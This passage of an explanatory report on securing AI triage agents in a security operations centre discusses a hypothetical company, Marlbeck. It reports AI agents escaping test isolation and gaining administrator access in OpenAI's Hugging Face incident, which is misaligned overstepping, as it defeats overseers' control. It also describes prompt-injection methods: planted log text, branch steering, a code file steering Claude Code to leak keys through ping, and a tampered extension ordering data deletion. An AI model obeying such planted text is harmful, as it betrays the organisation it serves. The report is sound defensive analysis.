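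CaMeL's measured benefit was small for the strongest models. Without it, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in the test, and that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. The better reason to use CaMeL is that its protection against added steps comes from the program's structure, so it does not depend on the model recognizing an attack.

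That protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration where every agent was running CaMeL, one agent summarized job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction. It then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

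The same fix would suit the Marlbeck pair in which one agent reads logs and the other controls the response tool. The log-reading agent could send an alert number and one of three verdicts, which ordinary software can check, but no free text.

### Why triage is a hard case

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the shared aim of these designs as ensuring that an agent does not make decisions based on untrusted data. This restriction barely limits an assistant that books meetings, because the user's request determines most of the steps. But a triage agent's job is to make decisions about untrusted data. The browser description that might contain a planted instruction might also contain the only sign of an attack, so discarding it would also help the intruder.

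An investigation also tends to change as evidence comes in. When Marlbeck's agent finds a successful login after a run of failed requests, it needs to look up that account, a step it had no reason to plan for. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the planner from the reader cannot work when the untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. Triage is a less extreme case, because Marlbeck could write a standard plan for each kind of alert, covering the address, the account and the machine. But the agent would then miss evidence outside the plan.

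An attacker can manipulate a CaMeL program's verdict even when its plan is perfect. Suppose the program asks the reader model whether an alert is harmless, then closes or escalates the alert based on the answer. If an intruder's cover story persuades the model to answer "harmless", the program closes the alert. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the attacker only chose between steps the planner had already allowed. In a SOC, that choice can decide whether anyone notices the intrusion.

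Marlbeck can still reduce the influence of one planted sentence by using the map-reduce design, in which a separate model judges each log entry and ordinary software escalates the case if any model finds an attack. A cover story in one entry could not affect the verdict on another. The design helps less when the intruder wrote text in every relevant entry, and it misses attacks that look suspicious only when someone reads several entries together.

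A more direct protection is to keep an alert open until the software finds evidence the intruder could not have written, such as a matching entry in Marlbeck's ticket system. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### Checking the output

Ordinary software can check a model's text and tool calls before they take effect. Google removes suspicious web addresses and potentially dangerous formatting from Gemini's answers, which blocks thefts that hide data in a link or image. Marlbeck's response tool could refuse to block the company's own gateway, and could accept an address only from the field that the firewall fills in itself. A similar rule stopped all the harmful actions in Nguyen's tests on a working response system, which suggests that such checks are worth having.

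Fixed rules suit a tool with a few known actions, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands or browse the web needs a more flexible check, such as a second model that judges whether each action is dangerous. Anthropic combines this kind of model with its probes in a setting called auto mode. It tested auto mode on Fable 5.1 with ten attack attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios. The attack success rate fell from 2.64% without safeguards to zero with auto mode on.

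This is a promising result for layered defences, but the attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacker did not adapt them to auto mode. The twelve retested defences had also often looked nearly perfect against attacks that were not adapted to them. Published 2026 results for layered defences seem to come from laboratory tests like this one, and there seems to be no field trial showing how often layers stop real intruders in a working SOC.

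Output checks are least effective for summaries. Software can compare a summary with the alert, but it cannot easily detect when a description such as "routine maintenance" is false.

### Asking a person

A company can also have a person approve the agent's actions. This could stop an attack that has fooled every filter, if the person recognizes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. They also point out that an attacker can disguise a harmful command as an ordinary one, or hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, which even an attentive reviewer could miss.

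Analysts can review an agent's requests carefully only if there are few enough of them. If Marlbeck received 3,000 alerts a day and an analyst spent two minutes checking the agent's decision on each, the checks would take 100 hours a day. If only 1% of the alerts led to a proposed response, checking just those would take one hour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes approval as a control for high-impact actions that are hard to reverse. At Marlbeck, isolating the server that checks logins might require approval, while the agent could block an outside address for an hour without it.

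The approval screen should show the reviewer the original log entry and mark which words came from outside, because the agent's explanation may repeat the intruder's story with correct internal details added, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Little research has measured how often reviewers catch a planted action, and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions are a reason not to assume that the rate is high.

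Approval does not protect against an agent wrongly closing an alert, because there is no action to approve. To catch these mistakes, Marlbeck could have analysts recheck a random sample of closed alerts. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any one wrongly closed alert, but if an intrusion leaves ten, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Each additional wrongly closed alert therefore makes the intruder more likely to be caught, provided that the analyst recognizes the attack before the damage is done.

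### Which safeguard answers which risk

| Risk | Most useful safeguard | What remains | Do injection defences help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes a verdict or summary | Comparison with records the intruder cannot write | Stories that no record contradicts | Partly |
| Planted text triggers an action | Removing the permission or restricting its targets | Misuse of the permissions that remain | Yes |
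| Planted text sends data out | Blocking outside destinations and removing links | Approved services that forward data | Yes |
| A file makes the model refuse or stop | Treating a missing verdict as a warning | A longer queue for analysts | Rarely |
| Malware evades a classifier | Several detection stages and repeated hardening | Changes that the training did not cover | No |
| Someone poisons a model or its training data | Testing on the company's own attacks and limiting the agent's commands | Triggers that no test includes | No |
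| Someone corrupts a software package | Fixed versions and an approved list | A compromised package already on the list | No |
| Staff paste in secrets, or an assistant finds exposed files | Technical limits on uploads and correct folder permissions | Tools the company does not know about | No |
| A provider keeps prompts | A contract that forbids storage, or a local model | The company's own stored prompts | No |
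| An agent attacks the wrong system | Network controls that allow only agreed targets | Harm to an agreed target | No |
| Analysts stop checking | Rechecking closed alerts and practising without the tool | Skills that fade unnoticed | No |

Injection defences do nothing about most of these risks and fully address none of them. A filter that recognized every planted instruction would still let through malware with twenty extra imports, because the malware contains no such instruction. It also wouldn't stop the depot clerk from receiving an administrator's password from a misplaced report.

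Even injection defences can leave a tool exposed to attacks that stop it from working. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 41 defences. All aimed to keep attackers from changing what an agent does, and 17 also protected confidential data, but none protected the agent's availability. An intruder who cannot get Marlbeck's agent to close an alert might still trap it in an endless loop of searches. Marlbeck can set a time limit for each alert and send unfinished ones to an analyst, and its older detection rules should keep raising alerts whether or not the agent is running.

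## How far do these risks differ from threats that security teams already know?

Many of the safeguards that would help Marlbeck most, such as limiting permissions, pinning software versions and keeping a second detection system, are older than language models. Each risk also resembles an older threat, and the table compares the six closest pairs.

| AI risk | Older relative | What carries over | What does not | Seen in real attacks? |
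|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website slips commands into a database query | Distrusting all input and limiting what a successful attack can reach | The complete fix, which separates commands from data | Attempts, in malware since 2025, but no confirmed success against a security product |
| Planted log text | Log forgery, in which an intruder adds false entries to a log | Keeping fields separate and storing logs where intruders cannot edit them | Removing special characters, because ordinary words can mislead a model | Only in tests |
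| Misused agent | Confused deputy | Least privilege and checks on the target of each action | Knowing whose request led to the action | Mostly in tests, with one real attempt through a coding assistant |
| Classifier evasion | Antivirus evasion | Several detection stages and frequent updates | Fixing one miss with one new signature, because the model needs retraining | Almost certainly, though malware that escapes a product may have beaten its signatures instead |
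| Poisoned model | Compromised software | Trusted suppliers, fixed versions and checks that nobody has altered a file | Finding the change by reading the code | Malicious packages and agent tools, yes; backdoored language models, only in tests |
| Overstepping agent | Insider who misuses access | Network limits, monitoring and a second person's approval | Background checks and the fear of dismissal or prosecution | Real companies' systems, but during tests and without an attacker |

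Classic log forgery exploits the log's structure. An intruder types a line break into the username box, then text that looks like a new entry, and anyone who reads the log sees a record of a login that never happened. Logging software can prevent this by replacing line breaks and other special characters. Replacing those characters would not have stopped LevelBlue's test on failed Windows logins, where the planted text was ordinary words joined by underscores.

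The confused deputy, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) studies in agent software, goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy's remedy was to make the user hand over a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write the output only where the user could. This remedy is hard to apply to Marlbeck's agent, because the agent decides whether to block an address based on a context that mixes the company's instructions with a stranger's text.

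In a real case that Shah mentions, an attacker tried to misuse an agent by inserting a prompt into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. Because the attacker had tampered with the software itself, this was also a supply-chain attack.

### Why databases have a complete fix

Suppose the software behind Marlbeck's tracking page pastes each visitor's parcel number into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the part meant for the parcel number, and the database then treats the rest of the visitor's text as commands. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language many databases use.

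A parameterized query prevents it in three steps:

1. The software sends the database a command with a gap where the parcel number belongs.
2. The database works out what the command does without using the visitor's text.
3. The database puts the visitor's text in the gap and uses it only as a value to look up.

If the visitor types a command, the database treats it as a parcel number and finds no match. The software doesn't have to recognize the attack, so the fix also works against wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

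In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. SQL injection and other attacks that confuse data with instructions have fixes that separate the two. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory according to its purpose and enforce the difference. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from a single sequence. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

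SQL injection also shows the danger of delay. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but David C says it peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Companies are now building language models into their software just as widely, but prompt injection has no complete fix that they could adopt later.

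David C's argument is about whether models can be guaranteed to ignore planted instructions, so the low attack success rates of the newest models don't refute it. Attackers who adapt still get past most defences, which is consistent with training that makes models likely to ignore planted instructions but doesn't guarantee it.

### The case for old remedies

Other researchers agree that models are easy to fool but argue that computer security has dealt with unreliable components for decades. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) draws on the eight principles for secure systems, including least privilege, that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues apply such principles to agents in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Fernandes, Jha and several of the same colleagues extend the argument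 in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

One proposal is to treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. The operating system checks every request to open a file or use the network, whether or not the program is trustworthy. Similarly, ordinary software called a reference monitor would compare each of an agent's actions with a written policy. The check would work the same way whether an attacker had manipulated the agent or the agent had made its own mistake.

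As evidence, both papers examine eleven attacks that researchers carried out on real products. In one, a code file contained hidden instructions for Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with *ping*, a command that checks whether another computer responds. *Ping* looks up a computer's name before contacting it, and the attacker ran the server that answered the lookup, so a key placed in the name reached the attacker. Claude Code required a person's approval for many other commands that could send data out, but by mistake it let *ping* run without approval. A security team would recognize this as an ordinary gap in a list of permitted commands.

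*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds that all eleven attacks violated the rule that secret information must not flow to untrusted places, and that at least six also violated least privilege. But the researchers made these judgements after the fact and did not rebuild the products to test whether they would stay useful with both principles enforced.

The same researchers also explain why the old principles are hard to apply to agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but the permissions an agent needs change with each request. Having a second model write the policy would bring back the original problem. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a checkpoint that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets an attacker exploit the 1% it misses.

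Tracking where information came from is difficult when a model combines text from several sources. Nobody can yet tell which source influenced which part of the answer, so the answer has to carry every source's label. Almost every verdict from Marlbeck's agent would then be labelled "written partly by a stranger", and a policy that blocked such verdicts would block nearly everything the agent does.

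The two sides are closer than they seem. Both expect the model to fail and recommend limits that don't depend on it, and David C thanks Johann Rehberger, one of Christodorescu's co-authors, for discussing the NCSC article. The two sides differ mainly on whether the remaining problem is new.

### False claims without instructions

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. In its example, an email requests a travel refund and claims the head of department has approved it. That claim is data, and the agent should act on it if it is true.

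They argue informally from such cases that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose Marlbeck's agent reads a claim that some suspicious traffic is an approved test, and has no other evidence. The company's testing contractor and an intruder could write the same sentence, so any rule based on the text alone must treat them alike. Accepting the claim would let the intruder go unnoticed, while rejecting it would mean that every real test raises false alarms.

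The argument applies only when the agent has no ticket system or other source to check the claim against. Human analysts face the same limit, and fraudsters forged approvals long before computers existed. To that extent, the most successful attacks on AI analysts are an old kind of deception.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well current defences handle false claims, using 4,200 pairs of emails, each pair identical except for one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to reply, while the other only said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The filters examined only the email and not the user's request, so they could not check the claimed authority.

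The researchers also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. The rates for neutral emails were only three or four points lower, so the replies resulted mostly from both models' failure to stay within the user's request rather than from the false claim of authority.

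Another result matters more to a SOC, because a triage agent needs to report planted instructions as evidence of an attack, while an office assistant can safely ignore them. The researchers gave both models 4,300 emails containing planted instructions written by people, and asked the models to summarize each email and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the instructions, but the original flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%.

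### Actions and verdicts

The case for using existing security controls is strongest when an AI agent takes actions. An agent with no tool for running commands cannot run a command that an attacker has planted in the text it reads, however persuasive that text is.

Older defences help less when an attacker manipulates an AI tool's verdict. When Marlbeck's agent closes an alert about a real attack, it is using a permission it was given on an alert it was meant to judge, so a reference monitor would not block it. Removing that permission would defeat much of the agent's purpose. Planted text that changes a verdict is the clearest new risk because it needs an AI tool to work, no established fix fully removes it, and it corrupts the defender's judgement.

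Agents that overstep their limits are only partly a new threat. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes OpenAI's Hugging Face incident to a failure to check every route out of the test environment. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the internet and to communicate between supposedly isolated runs. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An experienced tester might have found the same gap, so the remedy is familiar. But OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and still missed that route, which suggests that the remedy can be hard to apply completely against a capable agent.

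### When there is nothing to patch

When a researcher reports an ordinary software flaw, the vendor usually reproduces it and releases a corrected version, and customers check which of their machines still run the old one. This routine also works for some flaws in AI tools, including EchoLeak.

Patching doesn't work as well when a model treats a false log entry as true. There is no faulty code to fix, so the vendor can only retrain the model, change its instructions or add a filter. Each may make the attack less likely, but Marlbeck can't confirm from a version number that the problem is gone.

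The vendor may also fail to reproduce the fault. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so Shah ran each planted text five times. Suppose a text makes an agent run a planted command 8.8% of the time, the average for Claude Opus 4.6 in those tests. A vendor that tried the text five times would have a 63% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.912<sup>5</sup>). It would need 33 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

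The same arithmetic applies after a repair. Five attempts without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 50%. A useful report therefore has to include the number of attempts and failures, the exact model version, its settings and everything in its context. Even then, the provider may have replaced the model by the time someone reads the report.

Vendors may also decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. In its reply to Shah about its Model Armor filter, Google excluded guardrail bypasses from its reward programme "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is". The reply is only about rewards, so Google may still improve the filter. The exclusion also makes some sense, because anyone can reword an attack endlessly and claim a reward for each version. But it gives researchers less reason to report bypasses, and customers who rely on the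 filter may never hear about them.

In its reply to LevelBlue about the overlong Windows usernames, Microsoft cited its "bug bar", a public guide to how serious a flaw must be for an immediate fix. The decision is defensible, because Windows accurately recorded what someone typed. The harm arises only when another product passes the record to a language model and the model follows it as an instruction. Each maker could say that its own product worked as designed, which would leave Marlbeck to find and manage the combined fault.

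Judging by the few public cases, vendors seem more willing to act when they can change an ordinary component, as Google did with its log summaries and Anthropic did with its gateway. Before buying a triage product, Marlbeck could ask whether the vendor accepts reports of manipulated verdicts and tells customers about them.

### How the main lists classify the risks

Security teams often use shared lists to name risks and compare incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has two relevant lists of ten. One covers applications built on language models, with its latest edition published in August 2026. The other, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers AI agents.

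MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that many SOCs use to label alerts. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is the equivalent for attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a label for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" means attackers have used it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, contains the third scheme.

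| Risk | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a log or file | Prompt injection; agent goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection (Demonstrated) | Indirect prompt injection |
| Deceived agent uses its tools | Excessive agency; tool misuse | AI agent tool invocation (Demonstrated) | Compromising connected resources |
| Malware evades a classifier | No entry | Evade AI model (Realized) | Evasion |
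| Poisoned training data | Data and model poisoning | Training data poisoning (Realized) | Data poisoning; backdoor poisoning |
| Malicious tool for an agent | Supply chain risks | AI agent tool, under supply-chain compromise (Realized) | No close entry |
| Confidential data leaks | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM data leakage (Demonstrated) | Several kinds of privacy compromise |
| Agent oversteps without an attacker | Excessive agency; rogue agents | No close entry | Out of scope |

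OWASP's experts ranked prompt injection the top LLM risk for the third year in a row. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. That may be true, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used prompt injection because stolen passwords still worked.

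The ranking is better supported for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches the incident record. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

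Sources also use "incident" to mean different things. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present their ten categories as the experience of early users of agents, but one of their examples, EchoLeak, had no known victims. MITRE distinguishes more carefully between attacks that have been used and attacks that have only been demonstrated. For instance, it records that attackers have stolen private data through a malicious MCP server, but it labels indirect prompt injection only "Demonstrated". Malware writers have been planting text for AI analysts since 2025, so the lower label may reflect the lack of a confirmed success.

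MITRE's category for evading an AI model includes both deepfakes that fool identity checks and malware that escapes a detector, so the label "realized" alone doesn't show that attackers have beaten a security tool.

None of the three schemes has a good place for a cover story that persuades a language model to close an alert. OWASP could put it under prompt injection, although the story contains no instruction, or under misinformation, which covers credible but false output. MITRE's description of evasion fits it well, but MITRE and NIST both limit evasion to predictive AI, such as classifiers. NIST's taxonomy therefore separates a phishing page that fools a trained filter from one that fools a language model, even if both do the same harm to Marlbeck.

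NIST's taxonomy also leaves out failures that happen without an attacker, such as agents that exceed their authority, employees who paste secrets into AI tools and analysts who stop checking AI output. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of attacks. Its section on agents is less than a page long because NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025, before many companies used agents.

One of MITRE's less prominent entries closely fits a SOC: an attacker floods an AI system with junk data to create false detections and waste analysts' time. MITRE labels it only "Feasible". Marlbeck would still need its own category for wrongly closed alerts. Otherwise, its staff might record the same failure as prompt injection one month and misinformation the next, and nobody could tell how often it happened.
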